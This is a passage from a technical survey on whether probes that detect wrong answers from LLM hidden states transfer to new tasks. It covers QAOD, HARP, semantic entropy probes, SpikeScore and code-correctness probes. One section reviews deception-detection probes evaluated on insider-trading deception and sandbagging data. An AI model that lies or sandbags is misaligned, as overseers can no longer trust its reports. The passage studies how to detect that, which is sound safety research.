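| (3, 4) | (5, 5) | 1.4 × (3, 4) = (4.2, 5.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (3, 4) | (8, 9) | 2.4 × (3, 4) = (7.2, 9.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (4, 3) | (5, 5) | 1.4 × (4, 3) = (5.6, 4.2) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The first two answers differ only along the question's direction, so the projection makes them identical and removes any information about correctness that the difference carried. The first and third rows have the same answer state but different questions, and their remainders point in opposite directions. So v still depends on the question, although Yao and colleagues describe a probe on v alone as using no question context.

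They built two probes. The orthogonal-only probe reads v, while the joint probe reads both v and h_Q. Each combines 15 layers, and a small neural network makes the prediction. To choose layers, Yao and colleagues score how well a layer's features X separate the two classes:

F(X) = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

Each layer's score is the squared distance between the class averages divided by the total variance within the classes. A penalty discourages picking layers that resemble those already chosen. Within each layer, the method keeps the positions that account for 90% of a similar score.

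On new questions from the training datasets, the joint probe had the highest AUROC in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. For the transfer test, Yao and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ and tested it on BioASQ, the biology dataset whose probes stayed isolated in Azizian and colleagues' experiments. The models generated their own answers. The table also includes two scores that Yao and colleagues report outside their transfer test, one for SINdex, which measures how closely ten sampled answers agree in meaning, and one for the joint probe trained on BioASQ itself.

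| Language model | P_ik | MIND | Azaria and Mitchell's network | QAOD, orthogonal only | QAOD, joint | SINdex, no training | QAOD, joint, trained on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.451 | 0.484 | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.811 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.557 | 0.458 | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.653 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.585 | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.805 | 0.857 |
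| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.661 | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.814 | 0.860 |

P_ik and MIND are earlier probes on hidden states. The orthogonal-only probe beats every other transferred probe in all four models. It also comes within about 0.02 of an orthogonal-only probe trained on BioASQ, a small gap compared with those in most of the earlier transfer tests, but it trails the joint probe trained on BioASQ by 0.08 to 0.09.

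Yao and colleagues report a gain of "up to 21%" over the best white-box baseline (one that reads hidden states). That figure is a 21-point gain in AUROC over Azaria and Mitchell's network on Qwen3-14B. The best baseline in that row of the results table is P_ik, and the gain over it is 18 points. The largest gain over the best baseline in any row is 19 points, on Llama-2.

The baseline's score also varies between training runs. On Qwen3-30B, Azaria and Mitchell's network averaged 0.724 over five runs, compared with 0.636 in the table, and the orthogonal-only probe averaged 0.768. This reduces the probe's advantage from about 14 points to about 4. On Qwen3-14B, repeating the training runs widened the advantage to 26 points.

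SINdex beat the transferred probe in every model and needs no labels from any dataset. The probe is faster because it adds only about 2% to the time needed to generate an answer, while SINdex has to generate ten more answers.

Yao and colleagues used no BioASQ labels to build the probe. They chose layers and positions on the training data and kept the other settings fixed across all experiments. However, BioASQ is the only target they tried, and their recommendation to use the orthogonal-only probe for transfer is based on its results there. They did not test the probe on mathematics or other reasoning tasks, where earlier probes had also failed.

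### How much of the gain comes from the projection

Yao and colleagues repeated the BioASQ test with other inputs to the same kind of probe, including one that replaces the question's direction with a random one:

| Input to the probe | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| Answer, with a random direction in place of the question's | 0.642 | 0.726 |
| Question only | 0.711 | 0.730 |
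| Question and answer, no projection | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Orthogonal-only | 0.767 | 0.775 |

The projection scores 0.11 higher than the answer-only probe in Qwen3-14B and 0.05 higher in Qwen3-30B. In Qwen3-14B, the answer-only probe already scores 0.11 higher than Azaria and Mitchell's network, so about half of the total gain over that network comes from other parts of the design, such as reading 15 layers. In Qwen3-30B, a probe that reads both states without projection scores only 0.014 lower than the orthogonal-only probe.

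The question-only probe gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it can only learn which questions tend to produce errors. Yet it transfers better than the answer-only probe in both models, and the orthogonal-only probe improves on it by only 0.06 and 0.04. Since v also depends on the question, even this improvement may not come entirely from information about the answer.

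Yao and colleagues explain the gain by noting that the average of v moves less between the training datasets and BioASQ than the average of h_A does, and that the part along the question moves most. This shift could affect their probe because a neural network's ranking can change when all its inputs shift by the same amount. A linear probe's ranking wouldn't change, so training one on v would help test the explanation.

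They also used linear CKA, a similarity measure between 0 and 1, to compare the hidden states with labels for dataset (BioASQ or not) and for correctness. In Qwen3-14B, the answer states had a similarity of 0.207 with the dataset labels and 0.099 with the correctness labels. The projection lowered these to 0.114 and 0.068. The ratio of correctness similarity to dataset similarity was almost as high for the discarded part (0.58) as for the part they kept, v (0.60). The kept part had a clearly higher ratio only after they selected layers and positions (0.66 against 0.43). The projection may therefore be useful only with that selection.

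### Choosing components with the target's labels

Yao and colleagues use the question to get one direction, which they remove from each answer. Another option is to split the hidden states into many directions and keep only a few. Principal components are a natural choice because they are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. But high variance doesn't make a component useful. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.795 from the five directions with the most variance and 0.926 from five chosen using the labels.

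In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution), Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find components that transfer. They studied deception, not answer correctness, so their labels don't mark honest mistakes.

They averaged the layer-15 hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each response. The training data were 231 role-play responses in which the model had an opportunity to lie. They computed the top 100 principal components of these states, chose a subset S and trained a logistic regression with the score

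Σ_{k∈S} w_k (p_k·h) + b

where p_k is the k-th component and h is the standardised hidden state. The weights always come from the role-play data, and only the choice of S differs between methods.

The three test sets cover reporting on insider trades, later confirming or denying them, and sandbagging. A probe trained on the full role-play states scored 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on these sets. Probes trained on the target data within the same 100 components scored 0.87 to 0.95. So the components contain the necessary information, but the role-play probe weights them badly.

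For the oracle selection, Yoo and Skapars start with no components and repeatedly add the one that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples. They stop when no addition raises it by more than 0.001. To avoid testing on the examples that guided the search, they search on four fifths of the target data and test on the remaining fifth. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average. The resulting probe scored 0.929 on insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the probes trained on the target data.

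Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists. That is true in the sense that such a subset can be found, but it doesn't require the two kinds of deception to have anything in common. Suppose each of the 100 components separates the target classes by 0.3 standard deviations, in a random direction, and does the same for the source classes with unrelated signs. The full source probe then performs near chance on the target. But about half of the signs agree by luck, and target labels reveal which ones. With 15 of these components, the source-trained probe has an AUROC of

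Φ(0.3·√15/√2) = 0.79

With all 50 or so, it reaches 0.93. Testing on held-out target examples doesn't change this, because the lucky agreements also hold for new examples.

The selected components don't rule out this explanation. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, it selected only five components for more than one target. With three random sets of the same sizes, about four components would appear in more than one set. The two insider trading datasets shared none, although they come from the same scenario. Running the search with a source task unrelated to deception would show how much of the oracle's success requires a shared signal.

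Two simpler ways of choosing components also failed. Picking those with the largest weights in the source probe worked no better than using the full hidden state. Picking those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target scored below chance on sandbagging. The final weights still come from the role-play data, so this would make sense if some of the components that matter most for sandbagging point the opposite way in that data.

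Individual neurons selected on one task also transfer poorly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) covers six domains and five models, and reports that neuron-based classifiers average an AUROC of 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains.

### Choosing components by reading examples

Yoo and Skapars' second method selects components without using the target dataset. For each of the 100 components, they took the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They gave these to GPT-5-mini, which described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to components that reflected surface cues or task-specific phrasing. They ran the rating twice. No component received more than 6, and they kept the 19 that received a 6 both times.

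One of these 19 components contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. By comparison, GPT-5-mini gave a score of 3 to a component that contrasts talk of illness and leave with talk of project status, although the oracle had selected it for two of the three targets.

| Test set | Full hidden state | Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Oracle selection | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
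| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The third test set provides little evidence, since the full hidden state already scored 0.874 there. The chosen components also outperformed the 19 components with the most variance and the 81 left over.

This is better evidence of a shared signal than the oracle search, because the components were selected without target labels, which could have favored components whose signs agreed by luck. But it comes from one set of 19 components, from one model and one source dataset, and the insider trading reports include only 61 deceptive examples. Yoo and Skapars didn't compare this set with random sets of 19 components. Random sets might vary a lot in how well they transfer, so some could do as well by chance.

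The method may also work better for deception than for correctness. Denials, hedges and excuses are visible in the text, so a reader can tell from sixteen examples that a component tracks evasion, but wrong answers often look just like right ones. GPT-5-mini might still recognise a component that tracks hesitation, but that component would measure confidence and so miss confident errors.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

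Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, choose a subspace without looking at any task. They start from the output matrix W, which turns the final hidden state h into a score for each token in the vocabulary, Wh. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

with orthogonal directions vᵢ in activation space. Moving h along a direction with a small σᵢ barely changes the token scores. HARP keeps roughly the 5% of directions with the smallest σᵢ and discards the rest. A small neural network scores each token of the answer from these projections, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole answer.

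Hu and colleagues call the retained part the "reasoning subspace", but the decomposition shows only that the output layer makes little use of these directions. They could carry reasoning or anything else that doesn't affect the next token.

On new questions from the dataset it was trained on, HARP scored between 0.840 and 0.929 across four question-answering datasets and two models. On NQ with Qwen-2.5-7B, it scored 0.840, compared with 0.676 for randomly chosen directions and 0.629 for an equally small number of features without the projection. But all the other detectors in the main comparison work without correctness labels, and the study doesn't test a supervised probe on the full hidden state, which might do as well as HARP.

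A probe could also score better on the test data by detecting unfamiliar questions. Hu and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. They tested on a quarter of these, plus all the questions it had never answered correctly. Almost every answer to the second group is wrong, so a probe could raise its AUROC by recognising the group, without any information about individual answers.

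The evidence for transfer is thin. Hu and colleagues plot results for several pairs of source and target datasets and say that HARP generalises well, but they don't give the AUROCs for these pairs in the text. They highlight that after training on TriviaQA, HARP's performance on NQ was "nearly identical" to that of a detector trained on NQ. However, ordinary linear probes also transferred well between these two datasets in Azizian and colleagues' study. Without an ordinary probe in the same test, it isn't clear that the projection helped.

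### Filtering and alignment

The methods differ in what they need to know about the target task:

| Method | What it needs from the target | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| QAOD | only the question and answer it is scoring | the part of the answer state along its own question |
| Yoo and Skapars, oracle | labelled examples | all but 8 to 15 components |
| Yoo and Skapars, GPT-5-mini | no examples, but a description of the behaviour to detect | all but 19 components |
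| HARP | nothing | the directions that most affect the next token |

The oracle can't be used directly on a task without labels, and someone who has labels could train a probe on them. The other three could work on a new task, but only if that task already shares some signal with the training tasks, because they filter the hidden states and then apply the same probe everywhere. If correctness lies along (1, 0) in one task and (0, 1) in another, no filter can make a probe trained on the first task work on the second.

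Aligning the tasks would take a transformation R that maps one task's truth direction onto the other's, so that Rδ_A = δ_B. No published method with reported results appears to do this for answer correctness. Lee and colleagues list one candidate among their twelve alternatives, an orthogonal Procrustes alignment on 100 principal components, but give no score for it. In its standard form, this method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖, where the rows of X and Y are matching hidden states from the two datasets.

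The closest method with results comes from work on models that describe images. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TruthPrInt*, detect when such a model mentions an object that isn't in the picture. They compute the main principal components of the training states, K_train, and those of unlabelled test states, K_test, and represent each test state h as

K_trainᵀ K_test K_testᵀ h

Duan and colleagues report that this helped their detector keep false alarms low on a different image dataset and a different model. Their formula, which they call subspace alignment, works more like a filter. The product K_test K_testᵀ removes whatever lies outside the main test components, and K_trainᵀ then converts the result to training coordinates. If both sets of components span the same plane, the first step changes nothing within it, so a truth direction that had rotated by 90 degrees inside that plane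 would stay rotated.

Actual alignment of representations is more common between models. *CHORD* (2026) reports that three kinds of hallucination detector fell to nearly random accuracy when applied directly to another model of similar size. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) describes learned linear maps from one model's representations to another's, which allow a classifier trained on the first model to work on the second. Researchers can fit such a map because they can give both models the same text and pair the resulting hidden states.

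Two different tasks offer no such pairs, since no arithmetic problem corresponds to a particular trivia question. Matching the overall distributions of their hidden states wouldn't identify the right map either. If half of the answers are correct in both tasks and the two classes have similar spreads, a map that swaps correct and incorrect answers could fit as well as the right one. Telling the two maps apart requires some labels from the new task or some other signal related to correctness.

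## Training on the model's uncertainty instead of correctness

Researchers can train a probe to predict how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times, instead of whether those answers are correct. Correctness labels depend on each task's facts, so a probe can fit them partly by learning which topics the model does badly on. Variation among sampled answers is related to correctness, but researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer, and in the same way for biology, trivia and arithmetic. If hidden states represent this uncertainty similarly in every task, a probe trained to predict it should transfer better than one trained on correctness.

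In the first tests, probes trained on uncertainty beat probes trained on correctness by 2 to 11 points of AUROC on unseen datasets, but they did worse in a later test with more varied tasks. Detectors that measure uncertainty directly on the new task did better. All of these methods tend to miss errors that the model repeats every time.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word would overstate disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sample ten answers to a question, with enough randomness for the model to give different ones. Another language model then compares the answers, and two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

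H = −Σₖ p_k ln p_k

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30.

Semantic entropy describes the question, not any particular answer. In the example, an answer from the group of six and one from the group of three both get 0.90, although they can't both be right if the question has only one correct answer.

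The scale also depends on the type of question. Answers to a yes-no question can have only two meanings, so their entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, and Kossen and colleagues' probes for Llama-2-7B predicted very well whether entropy was high or low on that dataset, even from early layers. This was probably because recognising a yes-no question was enough. The same entropy value therefore may not mean the same thing across tasks.

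### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Sampling ten extra answers is expensive, so Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. For each training question, the model first generates one answer using its most likely words, and the researchers store the hidden state at the answer's last token. They then sample ten more answers and compute the entropy. To turn the entropies into two classes, they choose the threshold that minimises

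Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²

where H̄ is the average entropy in each class. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.5. Logistic regression then learns to predict the class, without using any correct answers. On a new question, a high predicted chance of high entropy counts as a warning that the answer is wrong.

The probe is only slightly less accurate at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so it may mostly detect which questions are hard.

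Kossen and colleagues compared this entropy probe with a logistic regression trained on correctness, scoring both on how well they detected wrong answers on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ and BioASQ. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average difference ranged from −2.0 to +2.8 AUROC points, depending on the model. On unseen datasets, the entropy probe scored higher for every model. The table also lists the layers each probe used.

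| Language model | Answers | Lead of entropy probe on unseen datasets (points) | Layers, entropy probe | Layers, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | short | 10.5 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | short | 9.9 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 7.7 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 7.9 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-70B | sentences | 2.2 | 74–78 | 76–80 |
| Llama-3-70B | sentences | 6.2 | 76–80 | 31–35 |

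In several models, the two probes use quite different layers, which could explain some of the lead. But in Llama-2-70B with short answers, the layers are almost the same and the lead is still 7.9 points, so the training target probably matters too.

The experiment is less demanding than it first appears. Some figure captions describe training on all tasks except the one tested, but according to the appendix, each probe behind the table's averages was trained on a single dataset. Training on several might have helped the correctness probe catch up. All four datasets also consist mainly of factual questions. The entropy probe still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

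Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts. In support, they found that probes predicted whether entropy was high or low more accurately than whether an answer was correct. They also suggest that correctness probes may learn which subjects the model is bad at. But an entropy probe can take a similar shortcut, as the yes-no questions show.

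One experiment suggests that the probe does more than recognise the type of question. When TriviaQA questions were accompanied by passages containing their answers, Llama-2-7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy had mostly been around 0.9, and it fell too, although the probe's training data contained no such passages. The experiment didn't test irrelevant passages, so the probe may have been responding to the longer prompt rather than to the information in it.

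### A test on more varied tasks

In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) included an entropy probe in a harder transfer test. Their six datasets cover trivia, common-sense questions, multilingual reading comprehension, conversational questions, competition mathematics and simple arithmetic. They trained each detector on each dataset in turn and tested it on the other five. The table gives average AUROCs.

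| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from samples, no training | 0.621 | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
| Entropy probe | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.527 |
| Mean-difference probe for correctness | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.563 | 0.564 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
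| SpikeScore with perplexity | 0.679 | 0.716 | 0.674 | 0.711 |
| SpikeScore with Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

The entropy probe is barely above chance and does worse than both the mean-difference probe and Azaria and Mitchell's network. Semantic entropy itself does clearly better on the same tasks. So the probe seems to fail mainly because it can't predict entropy on tasks it wasn't trained on, rather than because entropy is unrelated to correctness.

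This is not an exact replication, because Deng and colleagues used different models and trained their entropy probe to predict the numerical value of entropy instead of whether it was high or low. The multiple-choice questions may also have hurt the probe's performance, because they allow only a few different answers. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the advantage Kossen and colleagues found extends beyond factual questions.

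### SpikeScore: how a probe's score jumps during a dialogue

The method that Deng and colleagues propose, SpikeScore, still trains a probe on correctness. But instead of using the probe's score for the answer, it measures how abruptly the score changes when the conversation continues:

1. Train Azaria and Mitchell's network on one dataset to predict whether an answer is wrong.
2. Let the model answer a new question, then send it follow-up prompts until it has given 20 replies, including the first answer. The prompts come from a fixed library and get more demanding. Early ones can be as mild as "Great! Continue.", and later ones may ask for counterarguments or a revised answer.
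3. Apply the network to every reply, which gives scores s₁ to s₂₀ between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the largest value of |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁| over the dialogue. A high value suggests that the first answer was wrong.

The formula in the last step is large when the score jumps and then falls back, as these short sequences show:

| Scores | SpikeScore |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 |
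| 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.3 |

Deng and colleagues expect such spikes in any domain because models often change their answers when questioned repeatedly, and should do so more when the first answer was wrong. In one of their examples, two guests share 14 cookies equally, and the model answers that each gets 5. When asked to break the problem down, it corrects this to 7, then returns to 5 with the explanation that some cookies could be saved.

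Deng and colleagues also derive a lower bound of 0.775 on the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher SpikeScore than a right one. The bound assumes that wrong answers have at least twice the average SpikeScore of right ones, and that the scores don't vary too much. They checked these conditions on labelled answers from the test datasets. The conditions may not hold in a new domain, so the bound isn't guaranteed there.

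SpikeScore might also transfer because of its arithmetic. If a question's topic raises all 20 scores by the same amount, the increase cancels out. Reversing the probe doesn't change the result either. The last sequence in the table is the third with every score subtracted from 1, and both have the same SpikeScore. SpikeScore can therefore work even if the probe ranks the new task's answers backwards. This is useful in a detector, but it makes SpikeScore's success little evidence of a truth direction shared across tasks.

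In the transfer test, SpikeScore raised the AUROC of Azaria and Mitchell's network from about 0.57 to between 0.75 and 0.79. Much of the improvement comes from the dialogue. Perplexity, an untrained score based on the probability of the reply's words, reached 0.60 to 0.64 on the first answer alone and 0.67 to 0.72 when SpikeScore used it in place of the network.

SpikeScore's advantage over the best competing probe is less certain. ICR Probe, which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, came within 0.01 of SpikeScore in two of the four models. But in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), ICR Probe scored only 0.49 on unseen data. Detectors may rank differently on other models and tasks.

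SpikeScore was fairly robust to changes in the dialogue. Choosing different prompts from the library or telling the models never to contradict the user changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02, although the models often stopped following that instruction after four or five turns. The main drawback is the extra computation, since every answer needs 19 further replies. Semantic entropy usually needs about ten, and Deng and colleagues don't report whether it would perform as well as SpikeScore with a similar amount of computation.

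### Adding output probabilities to the hidden states

A cheaper option is to give the probe measures of uncertainty that the model already produces while answering. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* tests this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The probe is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It reads the 4,096 numbers of a middle-layer hidden state at the answer's last token, plus a few features that have the same definition in every task of a given format:

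- For multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy.
- For short answers, the average and maximum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is a token's probability, and the average and maximum entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

The researchers tested 36 transfers, in each of which a probe was trained on one or two datasets and tested on another with the same answer format. The extra features raised accuracy in 33 of them and AUROC in 32. The table shows AUROCs for some of the transfers in Llama-2-7B. The last column is for a probe trained on the target dataset using only hidden states.

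| Training data | Test data | Hidden state only | With extra features | Task-specific probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | TriviaQA | 0.565 | 0.634 | 0.796 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.777 |
| MMLU | RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| RACE | SWAG (likely next events) | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.776 |
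| SWAG | MMLU | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.718 |

The extra features help a probe transferred between TriviaQA and SQuAD nearly match the task-specific probe, but they help much less between factual and common-sense questions. All four drops in AUROC involve Llama-2-7B and SWAG.

The researchers attribute the failures to the random forest giving the extra features too little weight. An analysis of how much each input contributed to the predictions supports this for the forest trained on SWAG, where none of the extra features ranked at the top. But the extra features did rank at the top in the forests trained on MMLU and RACE, and adding them still lowered the AUROC when these forests were tested on SWAG. Llama-2-7B's option probabilities may be a poor guide to correctness on SWAG.

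The researchers report no probe trained on the extra features alone, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Orgad and colleagues had already found that a simple score from the model's output often performed as well as transferred probes. The four or five new features could therefore account for nearly all of the performance on unseen tasks, with the 4,096 hidden-state numbers adding little or even lowering it.

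*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* makes that comparison for another kind of feature, the entropy of attention heads, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. A probe on these entropies and a probe on hidden states both scored 0.87 on familiar data. On unseen data, the entropy probe scored 0.74 and the hidden-state probe 0.62. Using the entropies without training a probe also gave 0.74 on unseen data, so training helped only on familiar data.

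### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if the model had given the right answer ten times. An entropy probe learns to put both cases in the "low" class.

Such errors limit how useful entropy can be. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It repeats the same answer ten times for 480 of these questions and for 120 of the 400 it gets wrong. Even if every other wrong answer has a higher entropy than every right one, the AUROC is

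280/400 + (120/400) × (480/600) × ½ = 0.82

The second term counts half of the ties between repeated wrong answers and repeated right ones. The most cautious user could accept only answers with zero entropy. Of those 600 answers, 120 are wrong, which is an error rate of 20% that no stricter threshold can lower.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) observed this problem in real models. On BioASQ with Ministral-8B, entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refused nearly all questions. On TriviaQA, the paper compared semantic entropy with a logistic regression trained on correctness. The last row is the rank correlation between the two scores.

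| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.823 | 0.752 | 0.844 |
| AUROC, correctness probe | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.888 |
| Correlation | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

In Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong answers had entropy near 0, but the correctness probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score. Hidden states therefore contain information about errors that sampling misses, although the probe could get some of it from the question's difficulty. Combining the two scores generally worked better than using entropy alone.

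Larger models may not solve the problem, since *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that repeated errors stay as common or become more common as models grow. It also reports that four types of detector all perform poorly on these errors. Adding a second model to the probe helped, which makes sense if the two models don't always repeat the same errors.

SpikeScore might catch some repeated errors because its follow-up prompts challenge the answer instead of just repeating the question. But if the model consistently maintains a wrong answer for 20 turns, there may be no spike to detect. Deng and colleagues don't report separate results for such cases.

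When these methods transfer, this is evidence that tasks share a signal of uncertainty. That signal predicts correctness only to the extent that the model's answers vary more when it is wrong. To detect errors the model repeats, Phillips and colleagues had to add a probe trained on correctness labels. For a task without labels, that probe would have to be trained on labels from another task.

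## Whether a score that transfers measures correctness or difficulty, length and surface form

A probe can get a good AUROC on an unseen task without detecting which answers are right, for example by responding to the difficulty of the questions or to the length and wording of the answers.

Few transfer studies check whether their probes measure correctness rather than difficulty, length or surface form. The most thorough check, on computer programs, found that the probes mostly recognised problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at telling a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. Hidden states contain some information about whether an individual answer is correct, but there is little evidence that this information carries over to new tasks.

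### A probe that reads only difficulty

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 90% of the easy half right and 10% of the hard half. A probe gives a score of 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (score 1) | 450 | 50 |
| Hard questions (score 0) | 50 | 450 |

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

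0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

This is higher than most of the transfer scores reported so far, although the probe uses no information about the answers. If the model answers each question several times, the probe gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score, so its AUROC over such pairs is 0.5.

A difficulty probe's overall AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If the model gets 60% of the easier half right and 40% of the harder half, a probe that only separates the two halves scores 0.60, even if it separates them perfectly. Such a probe could therefore seem to transfer well to one benchmark and badly to another, even if it distinguishes harder from easier questions equally well in both.

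Such a probe is still useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but it can't help choose between several answers to one question.

### Program correctness and verdict correctness

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) measured both kinds of AUROC for two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers ran tests to see which programs worked. They then showed each model its own programs and asked for a one-word answer, Yes or No, on whether each program was correct.

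This gives two things to predict. Program correctness means the program passes its tests. Verdict correctness means the model's Yes or No agrees with the tests. If the model rejects a program that fails, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct.

Campos and colleagues compared six predictors from four families:

| Family | Predictor | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Confidence | the probability of Yes, or of the verdict given |
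| Agreement between samples | EigenScore | how far the hidden states of several programs for one problem spread out |
| Hidden states | Probe | logistic regression on the state just before the verdict |
| Hidden states | LAT | the main direction of difference between passing and failing programs for the same problem |
| Causal subspace | Value probe | logistic regression on six numbers computed from the hidden state |
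| Causal subspace | Counterfactual simulation | the effect of copying those six numbers into other runs of the model |

The last two methods first look for a small subspace that controls the verdict. The researchers take the hidden state h_b from one program and h_s from another, and replace h_b with

h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The six columns of R are orthogonal unit vectors, so this copies only the part of h_s in the subspace they span. Training adjusts R until the model gives the second program's verdict while processing the first. The value probe then takes Rᵀh, the six coordinates of h in that subspace, as input.

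The researchers tested two kinds of shift. In a benchmark shift, they trained on LiveCodeBench (algorithmic contest problems) and tested on BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries), or the reverse. In a language shift, they trained on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on another of these languages, keeping training and test problems separate. They chose each method's layer without using data from the shifted set.

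### What survived a change of language or benchmark

Each cell gives the AUROC in the training language, followed by the AUROC in a new language.

| Predictor | Program, Qwen3-Coder | Program, gpt-oss | Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | Verdict, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
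| LAT | 0.807 → 0.799 | 0.760 → 0.666 | – | – |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 → 0.806 | 0.820 → 0.710 | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.808 → 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.846 → 0.666 | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

For program correctness, the performance of confidence barely changes, but the trained methods lose most of their lead over it. Three of them stay about 0.05 ahead in Qwen3-Coder, and none is significantly ahead in gpt-oss.

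Campos and colleagues describe program correctness as transferring between benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench and 0.68 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench. But no trained method beats confidence by more than 0.006 in any of these tests, so the probes again add little to the model's own output. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), an earlier thesis from the same group, reports an AUROC of 0.90 within LiveCodeBench but finds that losses largely remain on real-world software projects.

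The scores are worse still when only programs for the same problem are compared. Under language shift, every method scores between 0.58 and 0.64 on these pairs, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 over all pairs. LAT also scores in this low range, even though its direction comes from differences between programs for the same problem.

Campos and colleagues also trained probes at three positions. One was the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. The arrows again show the change from the training language to a new one.

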